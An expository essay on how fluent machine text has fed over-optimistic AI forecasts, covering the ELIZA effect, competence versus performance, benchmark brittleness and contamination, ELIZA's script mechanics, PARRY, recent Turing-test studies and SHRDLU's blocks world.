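# Expert forecasts of AI progress, fluent text and brittleness

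## How a fluent answer becomes a forecast

Since the 1960s, computers have produced passable English, and some of the people who build or study them have taken that English as a sign of what was coming. The systems range from ELIZA, a conversation program from 1966, to today's large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long intermediate work before it answers. These systems have little in common internally, but they share fluency, the quality of text that is grammatical, coherent and suited to its context, regardless of what produced it.

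Forecasts of AI progress have often been far too optimistic. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects some early examples. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, predicted that something not far from the robots of science fiction would come out of the laboratory in ten or fifteen years. Fluent text tempts people to be more optimistic still, because they have spent their lives judging one another by what they say. Critics have made the opposite mistake of taking a program's silly answer as proof that no such program could ever do better.

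### The inference, step by step

Spelled out, the reasoning from text to forecast goes roughly like this:

1. The program writes apt text.
2. A person who wrote that text would understand it.
3. So the program understands it.
4. A person who understands that much can do many other things, such as plan a journey or notice a bad argument.
5. So the program will soon do those things as well.

The observation about the text is usually correct, and the two claims about people hold for most people most of the time. The problem arises when the reasoner applies a pattern found in people to something that is not a person. The tendency to do this, and to attribute understanding or feeling to a program because of its text, is called the "ELIZA effect" after the 1966 program.

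People disagree about what "understand" means. The sense that matters to a forecaster is being able to use a statement correctly in new situations. In that sense, "the program understands" is a prediction, which anyone can test by changing the situation. The prediction may be true, but apt text alone cannot show whether it is, because the program may have produced the text in a way that no person would.

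Even if it does turn out to be true, the forecast can still fail, because a machine can have one human ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued, as the blog post *Performance and Competence* reports, that a person who can do one sophisticated task can probably do many others, but that we can't assume this of a machine. Mitchell quotes another roboticist, Hans Moravec, who found it comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The word "soon" also adds a claim about speed, and a sample of good text is no evidence for that claim.

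### Being good at language and being good at thought

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, say it is a fallacy to believe that whatever is good at language must also be good at thought, or that whatever is bad at thought must be bad at language. They note that the two beliefs are logically equivalent, because each is the contrapositive of the other. An enthusiast who takes a model's good prose as a sign of thought is therefore making the same assumption as a critic who dismisses its grammar because it cannot reason.

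Their remedy is to split linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. A formally competent speaker uses "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but rejects "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specifically linguistic: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and working out what other people think and intend. In one of their examples, models handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax has improved, so have the semantics.

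There was strong evidence that the models had formal competence. On BLiMP, a test of choosing between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, a model that had learned from about as much language as a child hears scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence was patchy, varying by domain and by task within each domain. That assessment dates from April 2024, before the first reasoning models. Mahowald and colleagues did not present it as a ceiling, arguing that text carries so much information about the world that a model could in principle acquire much of functional competence from text alone.

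Evidence from brain imaging and brain damage supports distinguishing skill with language from reasoning and knowledge of the world. Imaging shows a network of areas, typically in the left hemisphere, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or listen to music. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, go on speaking but lose knowledge of facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

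This shows that fluency and thought can separate in people. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) examined whether they are also separate inside language models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They note that some neuroscientists dispute the account of the brain, arguing that it relies too much on imaging or that it shouldn't separate the two kinds of language use at all. They tested five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on ten main tasks. One formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". One functional task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

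For each task they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that does the job nearly unaided. To test a candidate, they ran the model on the original sentence but fed everything outside the circuit with signals from a corrupted one ("The key on the cabinet"). They then computed

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the intact model's score, m_0 its score on the corrupted sentence alone, and m_C its score when only the circuit carries the original. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers the whole performance. Hanna and colleagues kept the smallest circuit they could find that reached 0.85, and these were small indeed: on average 0.71% of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement, and 3% for remembering the colours of objects.

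Formal circuits shared only slightly more connections with each other than with functional circuits, so by that measure the models contained nothing like the brain's language network. The typical pair of formal circuits shared 15% of the connections found in either, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional circuit. A division did appear when circuits were tested on each other's tasks. A circuit for one formal task typically recovered 0.11 of the performance on another, and the figure for two functional tasks was 0.14. Between formal and functional tasks, it fell to 0.05 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Even 0.14 is low, but the machinery that gets "are" right evidently contributes almost nothing to working out when a war ended. The same models also did well on most of the functional tasks by other means, so a separate mechanism doesn't imply that an ability is missing. All five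 models were small by current standards and had no training in following instructions, and larger reasoning models may be organised differently.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, raise a difficulty for any verdict of this sort. An examiner can give a person with aphasia a puzzle that involves no words. A language model meets its reasoning tests as text, so a score mixes skill with language and skill at the problem, and nobody knows in what proportion. Hanna and colleagues answer part of this with two extra tasks that contain no ordinary language, bare sums and the repetition of random symbols, whose circuits overlapped with the formal ones about as little as the other functional circuits did. The worry stands for tests that look only at a model's answers, which is nearly all of them.

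### Names and first steps

Habits of speech make it easier to turn a fluent answer into a forecast. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", such as naming the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". A researcher who does this has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott advised naming the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody still believed that it understood.

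Mitchell extends the complaint to tests. Researchers compare language programs on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers, and name them after the abilities they hope to measure, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When a program scores above the human average on a test with that name, it is easy to report that machines have surpassed people at understanding language, and several headlines did. Mitchell grants that specialists know the names are shorthand, but thinks the shorthand shapes their thinking too. Her evidence is a collection of quotations, including one in which a DeepMind researcher describes what the Go program AlphaGo "thought" about its chances. The quotations show how people talk, but it is harder to show whether this affects their forecasts.

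The other habit is to treat each success as a first step towards general intelligence. Commentators did this with the chess computer Deep Blue and later with GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and traced its history in AI in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012). Calling a success a first step assumes that further steps along the same path will lead to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

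The joke is good, but it is limited as an argument because everyone already knows that trees stop well short of the moon, whereas nobody knew in advance how far any given AI method would reach. A string of successes on varied tasks is some evidence that a method will reach further. Dreyfus's point is most defensible as a demand for that evidence. A forecaster who calls a result a first step should have some reason beyond the result itself to expect further progress.

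### Words for the ways a test goes wrong

*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance after a change that would barely trouble a competent person. For example, a program might name the capital of France but fail when "capital" is misspelled in the question. Often the cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was built or trained on and the data it is later used on, as when a hospital uses a program trained on newspaper reports to process doctors' notes.

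Researchers also use *adversarial variation*, which means changing test items to expose failures while keeping the right answer clear to people. For instance, they might add a remark about the weather to an arithmetic problem about apples. A *meaning-preserving change* rewords or reformats an item without changing the correct answer, such as by listing the options of a multiple-choice question in a new order.

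Such changes matter because a program can be right for the wrong reason. A *shortcut* is a regularity in the data that yields right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. Mahowald and colleagues describe programs that judged whether one sentence follows from another by counting the words they shared. Once that regularity was removed, the programs' scores could drop to chance. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. For example, the data may include an old exam posted on a public website with its answers. Both shortcuts and contamination reduce *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after.

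### How a brittleness test works

In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives a program 200 questions, and it answers 180 correctly, or 90%. She rewords every question without changing the answer, and the program then gets 150 right, or 75%, a drop of 15 percentage points.

Some of that drop could be luck in which questions she picked. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. It equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. Here it is about 2.1 points for the original score, 3.1 for the altered one, and roughly 3.7 for the difference if the two sets are treated as independent. The conventional 95% range for the true drop is then about 8 to 22 points, so the drop is very probably real. With only 20 questions and the same percentages, the range would run from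 a loss of 38 points to a gain of 8, which is too wide to show whether the drop was real.

Each altered question is paired with an original, so she can also compare the answers pair by pair. Perhaps 38 answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The net loss is 30 questions, as before, but 46 answers changed when none should have. Some programs give different answers even to the same question, so van Dijk and colleagues recommend asking each question several times and in several paraphrases.

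She still does not know whether the program is brittle or the new questions are harder. To find out, she needs to test people on both versions. If a control group scores 92% on the originals and 90% on the altered versions, people lose 2 points and the program loses 15, which leaves 13 points to explain. If people fall from 92% to 78%, the program has lost only one point more than they have, and there is little to explain. Researchers have mistaken difficult test items for a model's weakness. Mahowald and colleagues cite a re-examination of grammatical errors by GPT-2, a 2019 model, which found that the apparent deficits occurred on sentences that people also find difficult.

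Without a human control group, a critic tends to compare the program with an imaginary person who never makes mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", meaning that nonhuman performance is scored against an inflated picture of human competence. Using real people also complicates the comparison. They cannot set aside what they already know, and *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that they tire over a long series of trials, while a program does not.

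### From a failure to a missing ability

If a drop remains after these checks, people may draw the opposite inference. They may conclude that the program does not understand, because it failed a question that anyone who understood would have answered, and that programs of its kind therefore never will.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance to ask how one could tell whether a machine's strange errors reflect a deep difference in capacity or something superficial. Milliere and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, trace the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. They describe competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. (Mahowald and colleagues say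 their formal and functional "competence" does not have this meaning.) Someone who can add sometimes makes mistakes when tired or hurried, and nobody concludes that she cannot add. Van Dijk and colleagues likewise observe that people commit formal errors in reasoning all the time and are still regarded as capable thinkers.

A child or a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, the phrasing of the question affects how well children do on tests of understanding another person's beliefs. Language models face obstacles that children do not, such as receiving text in chunks called tokens. Tokens often do not match words and seldom match letters, so a question about spelling may partly test how well a model handles the format of its input.

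Showing that AI will never do a task takes much more evidence than one failure. Some linguists held that no system could learn the nested structure of sentences from the statistics of text alone, a claim that Mahowald and colleagues say language models have overturned. Similarly, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report that certain visual reasoning tasks may not require a feedback mechanism that earlier work had suggested was necessary.

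However, the distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure, since any wrong answer might be a slip and any bad score might be the fault of the test. Such an excuse can be tested, because if it is correct, the model should do well once the obstacle is removed. Someone who blames a model's failure on the wording of a question should therefore supply a better wording and report the model's score on it.

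## ELIZA and PARRY: conversation programs and the forecast of automated psychotherapy, 1966 to 1979

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a large shared computer, and the program typed back a reply. The paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a conversation that became famous. When the user reported that her boyfriend said she was depressed much of the time, ELIZA replied, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". Weizenbaum then explained how the program produced such replies, because he wanted readers to stop being impressed by it.

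### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA worked from a script, a set of keywords with rules for handling the sentences that contained them. Weizenbaum kept the script separate from the program so that people could write new ones, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German. The DOCTOR script, used in the famous conversation, made ELIZA respond roughly as a psychotherapist would. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 words.

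One of the user's sentences was "My mother takes care of me." ELIZA scanned it from left to right, looking up each word, and found the keyword "my". During the scan it also exchanged first and second person, which turned the sentence into "your mother takes care of you". It then tried the rules listed under "my". Each began with a decomposition rule, a template for cutting a sentence into parts. The first was

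(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)

A 0 matches any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY matches any word that the script labels as a relative. The sentence matched, and its five parts were an empty string, "your", another empty string, "mother" and "takes care of you".

Each decomposition rule came with several reassembly rules, which are templates for building a reply. ELIZA went through them in order, so that it would not repeat itself too soon. It had used the first, "Tell me more about your family", one turn earlier. The second was

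(WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5)

where the 5 stands for the fifth part of the sentence. ELIZA therefore typed, "Who else in your family takes care of you". The user answered "My father", and the third rule on the list produced "Your father".

Many sentences contain more than one keyword, so Weizenbaum ranked the keywords. His example was "I know everybody laughed at me". If the program had used "I", which comes first, it might have replied, "You say you know everybody laughed at you". He ranked "everybody" higher, so the program replied, "Who in particular are you thinking of". He reasoned that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody specific in mind, and he put this knowledge about people into the script by hand.

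If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA could give a stock reply such as "Please go on" or use a stored remark. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program saved an altered copy of that sentence for later. Early in the conversation, the user typed that "my boyfriend made me come here". Near the end she typed only "Bullies", and ELIZA asked whether this was connected with her boyfriend making her come. The question reads like a therapist's insight, but ELIZA had found no keyword in her input and reused the saved sentence.

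### Inputs that exposed the program

In 2021 researchers found a printout of an early version of ELIZA among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got it running on an emulation of the original computer. When one of them typed "your spoon is too big", the program replied, "What about your own spoon is too big". The rule puts "What about your own" in front of whatever follows "your", which works for "Tell me about your spoon" but not when a verb follows the noun.

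The restored program also crashed on "you are 999 today" because it treated the number as a location in the computer's memory. The crash is weak evidence about the method, since it came from a bug in one version, which also lacked some features of the published one. The spoon reply is better evidence because the script printed in 1966 contains the same rule.

Some of ELIZA's failures were harder to spot because each reply sounded fine on its own. If a user typed "I am not married" and, a little later, "My wife is ill", ELIZA could answer under the published script with "Is it because you are not married that you came to me" and then "Tell me more about your family". A person who was listening would ask about the wife. Weizenbaum used almost this case to illustrate what a better program should detect. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether one could draw valid conclusions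 from what one was told, not whether one could keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions because it discarded each sentence after replying, apart from the few it stored. He added that this limit lay in the program itself, so no script could remove it.

This verdict does not automatically extend to later systems that resemble ELIZA only on the surface. Large language models in 2024 could lose track of a long conversation, but they routinely answered questions about earlier remarks. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) was therefore already wrong when it contended that such models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once a user changes direction or refers to something said earlier. As the paper's own description acknowledges, these models work from the whole conversation so far, whereas ELIZA discarded nearly all of it.

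### Why a therapist, and what the program was for

Weizenbaum needed a kind of conversation in which one speaker could know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. DOCTOR imitated the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, in which the therapist largely repeats the patient's words back to her. Because the patient credited the program with background knowledge and reasoning that it did not have, Weizenbaum did not need to store facts about the world in it.

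Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret what a computer types, though many people have taken it for an attempt at an artificial conversationalist. His evidence includes the title of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication, and an unpublished outline in which Weizenbaum planned experiments on people who believe they have been understood when only a fragment has got through. Shrager also cites a 1962 article on a program that played a board game, in which Weizenbaum sarcastically suggested that the programmer of an "artificially intelligent" program could measure his success by multiplying the percentage of observers he fooled by the time they took to catch on.

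The case is persuasive, though Weizenbaum gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a plainer account in the 1970s, saying he had been looking for a setting where a program could keep up an illusion of mutual understanding. The two accounts are compatible. Either way, he never ran the experiments. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-way conversation, but they complained that disputes about the computer's supposed intelligence distracted people from the research.

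### Several hundred patients an hour

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier software, wanted a program that would treat people. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) described their own program, which held typed conversations much as ELIZA did. They forecast that a purpose-built computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour".

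Retellings of the forecast tend to omit its conditions. Colby and his co-authors said that the program needed more work before clinical use and would spread only if the method proved beneficial. They expected therapists to design and run the system, not to be replaced by it, and they gave no date. Their figure of several hundred patients an hour relied on time-sharing, then a new technique that let many people use one computer at once. According to Lane and colleagues, MIT's time-sharing system served around 30 users at a time, so the figure was ambitious but not absurd.

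They also did not argue that the program understood anybody. They described a human therapist as an information processor following decision rules, and on that view a machine with the right rules should be able to do the job. The weak point was their theory of therapy, because a transcript of apt replies was no evidence for it.

Weizenbaum attacked that theory in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He asked what psychiatrists must think they are doing with patients if they believe a mechanical parody of one interviewing technique captures anything essential about it. His main objection was moral. He held that computers ought not to do some things even if they can, including treating people in distress, but he did not claim that AI was impossible. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on the book, connects its argument to the idea that human thought is not reducible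 to logical functions. Better programs could be evidence against that idea, but they would not weaken the moral objection.

Computer therapy did not spread through hospitals in the years after the forecast, and nobody tested ELIZA itself in a clinic. Colby was still working on the idea three decades later. In *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, he introduces himself as a psychiatrist interested in using computer programs for talk therapy. By then the approach had shifted to cognitive therapy, which teaches patients to examine their habits of thought and much of which can be set out as lessons and exercises. In 1990 Selmi and colleagues reported a small randomised trial in which depressed patients improved about as much with a computer course of this kind as with a therapist.

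Automated therapy through free conversation took longer. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth reported a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a generative language model, with about 210 adults. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among its users than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, much as the 1966 paper had described. A waiting list is a weak comparison, however, and the trial did not show that the program matched a therapist.

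The forecast's claim about capacity has come true, since one online service can now talk to far more than a few hundred people an hour. The clinical condition took much longer to meet, even in part. The trials also weaken one reading of Weizenbaum's reply, that mechanised therapy could have no therapeutic value, but they don't affect his moral objection.

### How strong is the evidence for the ELIZA effect?

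Weizenbaum's most famous evidence that people credit programs with too much is a story about his secretary. In a 1967 article he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He retold the story in his 1976 book and drew a much larger conclusion, that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

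The story does not support that conclusion. If the secretary knew she was typing to a machine, she was not deluded about it. Weizenbaum does not report asking her about her reasons. She may have felt that the machine understood her, or she may just have disliked having her employer read over her shoulder, as most people would when writing about private matters.

Weizenbaum's other evidence is also thin. The 1966 paper reports that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but it doesn't give their number, the total number of subjects, or what they had been led to expect. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares the surviving versions of the famous conversation and finds that somebody tidied it up, so the published version is not a verbatim record. In a typescript from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father and doesn't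 mention a mother. "He's right" became "It's true" in print. The project could not identify the woman, whom later writers often confuse with his secretary, and suspects that Weizenbaum drew on several conversations.

There is better evidence for a milder version of the effect. In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate how well it had performed. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different one did. Participants in this line of research generally denied that they would treat a computer that way. People can therefore behave politely towards a machine without believing that it has feelings or understands them, and the secretary may have been doing something similar. Weizenbaum's anecdotes do not distinguish between social behaviour, a feeling of being understood, and a mistaken belief about the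 program, and only the mistaken belief leads directly to a bad forecast.

### PARRY, the simulated patient

Colby's next conversation program, PARRY, simulated a patient rather than a therapist. His group at Stanford introduced it in 1971. The simulated patient was a paranoid man of 28 who bet on horses, had quarrelled with a bookmaker and believed that the Mafia was after him.

PARRY kept more internal state than ELIZA, including three numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. The program searched each input for threats, insults and topics connected with the man's delusion, and adjusted the numbers in response. An insult, for example, raised anger. Between provocations the numbers gradually fell, mistrust more slowly than the others. Their levels influenced the choice of reply, so the same question could get a civil answer early in an interview and a hostile one later. Certain words also led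 towards the delusion step by step, from horses to bookmakers to the underworld. PARRY could therefore carry a mood and a story from one turn to the next, although it still recognised its input largely by matching patterns.

Colby intended PARRY as a working model of paranoia. To check it, he adapted the test proposed in 1950 by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell machine from human. Eight psychiatrists interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing at first that one was a program. Colby's group then mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. The group repeated the exercise with 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied (48%) were right.

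Both results are consistent with guessing, but by the standard-error formula used earlier, the 95% range for the psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 67%, so the test could not rule out that psychiatrists in general would be right two times in three. More than half of those contacted never answered. Those who did could only read transcripts and could not question PARRY themselves, which is how a sceptic would normally expose a program.

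The larger problem was PARRY's role as a paranoid patient. If a patient ignores a question or suddenly starts talking about gangsters, a psychiatrist takes it as a symptom. A program that has failed to parse the question may produce the same reply, and the transcript will not show which happened. A successful imitation therefore proves less when the role requires little of the speaker. Weizenbaum made this point in a sarcastic letter to a computing journal in 1974, announcing a program that perfectly simulated an autistic child because it did not respond to anything. The joke is unkind to autistic children and to Colby, but its reasoning is sound.

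Colby could reply that PARRY's oddities were supposed to be of a particular kind, and that judges could check whether they were. When his group asked judges to rate transcripts on separate scales, they rated PARRY as more bizarre than the patients and worse at understanding language. A yes-or-no question had not revealed this difference. The group's 1979 paper on another test with psychiatrists referred in its subtitle to "the limitations of Turing-like tests".

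### ELIZA in the Turing tests of the 2020s

Turing's original game had a man pretending to be a woman, and Turing asked whether a judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, although people often treat the figure as the pass mark.

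The forecast came true late. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize. In 2023 an online game let more than 1.5 million people chat for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games with a model.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, then ran controlled tests. They included ELIZA as a baseline to detect careless judging, since attentive judges should recognize a program from 1966 as a machine. In the first test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges unexpectedly took ELIZA for a human 22% of the time, compared with 20% for the most successful version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

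Part of the explanation is that ELIZA's replies contain so little. They show no suspiciously wide knowledge and none of the chatty helpfulness that people associate with AI assistants. Some judges also thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI and must be a person being difficult. Those judges noticed the poor replies but wrongly attributed them to a person. They did not credit a program with understanding, so the 22% is not a measure of the ELIZA effect.

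Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each judge a five-minute conversation with a single partner, human or machine. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and real people 67%. Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the comparison. Judges did no better than chance at identifying it, but they took it for human less often than they did real people. Turing had predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4 passed easily by that standard, because judges identified it correctly only 46% of the time. They identified ELIZA correctly 78% of the time, eight points above Turing's figure.

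A three-party design removes some of this ambiguity. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a person and a program side by side for five minutes and then choose the human. Random guessing would pick the program 50% of the time. GPT-4.5 was chosen 73% of the time when told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's Llama 3.1 was chosen 56% of the time with the same instructions. Without the character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. GPT-4o, also without a character, was chosen 21% of the time, slightly below ELIZA's 23%.

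The judges mostly made small talk, asking what their partners had been doing that day or probing their opinions and sense of humour. Comparatively few set problems that required reasoning, so very little in a typical conversation tested whether either partner could draw conclusions from what it had been told. Judges rarely said something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model drop its instructions, though both worked better. When they explained their choices, they tended to mention style and personality.

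A later version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* included 15-minute conversations, and the models still passed. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that with the right prompts, the models could show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans". The researchers supplied those prompts. In Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, Bergen suggested that the models were better at appearing human than at working out how to do so.

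The result may also hold in languages other than English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, in a test that 36 people completed. If each person gave one verdict, the standard error for a pass rate near 50% is about 8 percentage points, so a test this small could miss a sizeable difference between the model and a person.

Passing these tests shows that people cannot reliably pick out the machine in a short conversation, which is important to anyone worried about fraud. It is weaker evidence about the mind behind the text. Judges should pick a perfect imitation over a real person half the time, but they picked GPT-4.5 nearly three-quarters of the time, so it fitted their idea of a human better than the actual humans did.

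The scores are also a poor guide to what else a system can do. Judges chose GPT-4o and ELIZA over a real person about equally often, although GPT-4o could write working programs and translate between dozens of languages and ELIZA could do neither. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was given a character to play, though its knowledge of the world had not changed.

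## SHRDLU: a program that understood only its blocks world, 1968 to 1973

People who used SHRDLU mostly asked it to act on what they told it, which the judges in those Turing tests seldom asked of a program. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU as a doctoral student at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A screen showed a simulated table with coloured blocks, some pyramids and a box. The user typed commands, questions and statements about them in English, and the program typed replies and moved the objects with a simulated arm.

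In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*, Winograd started from the belief that a computer cannot deal with language unless it understands the subject being discussed. On that principle, a program that translated newspapers would need to know everything a newspaper reader knows. He therefore chose a subject small enough to describe completely, which researchers came to call a microworld. This let him combine grammar, meaning and reasoning in one program. Winograd (1973) observed that most earlier projects had attempted a single component of language.

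### From a typed command to a moving arm

In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) explained the parts of the program to an audience in Tokyo. A parser with a large grammar of English worked out the structure of each sentence. A dictionary represented the meanings of words as small procedures. A model of the table listed facts such as (SUPPORT B1 B2), meaning that object B1 supports object B2. A planner held procedures for changing the scene and drawing conclusions about it.

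SHRDLU's dictionary defined a cube as a block with equal dimensions. It had two definitions of "contain", because a box contains a block inside it, while a stack contains a block as one of its parts. The program chose between them by checking what kind of thing contained the block.

One of the user's commands was "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box." The command is ambiguous because "on the block" may describe where the pyramid is or where it should go. Ben-Avi's *Shrdlu* traces how the program chose between the two readings. The parser identified "put" as the verb of a command and looked next for a phrase naming an object. It took "the blue pyramid on the block" and passed it to the routines for meaning, which searched the model for a blue pyramid standing on a block and found none. The parser then shortened the phrase to "the blue pyramid" and tried "on the block in the box" as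 the destination. The model contained exactly one block in the box, so the program accepted this reading. If the pyramid had already been standing on the block, the program would have interpreted the same command as an instruction to put it in the box.

The program then turned the sentence into instructions for the planner, which worked by setting goals and subgoals. Winograd illustrated this with an arm that has to grasp block B1 while it is holding B2. The procedure for grasping checks whether the hand is already holding something else. If it is, getting rid of that object becomes a subgoal, which leads to further subgoals:

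```
(GRASP B1)
  (GET-RID-OF B2)
    (PUTON B2 TABLE1)
      (PUT B2 (453 201 0))
        (MOVEHAND (553 301 100))
```

The numbers are positions in the scene, and each line is a step toward the one above it. The program kept parts of this structure after it had finished, to answer questions. If the user asked why it had put B2 on the table, it looked one line up and replied that it had done so to get rid of B2. If the user asked "why" again, it went up one more line and replied that it had done that to grasp B1. For a "how" question, it looked down and listed the subgoals.

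In the published dialogue, the user asked why the program had picked up a green pyramid. It answered, "To get rid of it". In reply to further questions, it said it had done that to clear the red cube, and had cleared the cube to put it on a large green one. The green cube was part of a stack the user had requested. When the user asked why it had built the stack, the program replied, "Because you asked me to."

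### Better evidence than ELIZA's

SHRDLU's answers could be checked against a scene that the user could see, whereas a patient could find sense in almost anything ELIZA typed. When the user claimed that five blocks had earlier been to the left of the box, SHRDLU replied that there had been only four and listed them. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it answered that it could not explain a non-existent event.

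SHRDLU could also, in a small way, draw valid conclusions from what it was told, which Weizenbaum had considered the crucial test. The user typed that he owned every block that was not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. When he asked whether he owned the box, the program said no, because the box had a pyramid in it and the program counted that as support. Later the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. The program used this definition both to report that the scene contained no steeples and to build one when he told it to.

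SHRDLU's explanations were also good evidence, because the program read its reasons from a record of the goals behind the arm's movements. They were accurate as far as that record went. ELIZA used no such process when it asked whether the user's remark had to do with her boyfriend.

SHRDLU's understanding had gaps even inside the blocks world. When asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, the program answered "I don't know", because the scene contained no example and it could not inspect its own procedures. When then told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. A person who knows what a pyramid is would have answered the question without trying to stack two. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1977 that the program also had a limited understanding of ownership. It could work out which objects were labeled "owned", but it could not check for a receipt, and it moved the user's blocks just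 as it moved anyone else's.

SHRDLU could correctly use statements about the position, size and colour of blocks in new situations, so it had understanding in the forecaster's sense, though only over a very small range.

### Three to eight years

The best-known forecast of the period appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI group at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level a few months after it began educating itself. Darrach asked other researchers about the prediction. Many thought the timetable wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common response, but by Darrach's account all of them expected such a machine.

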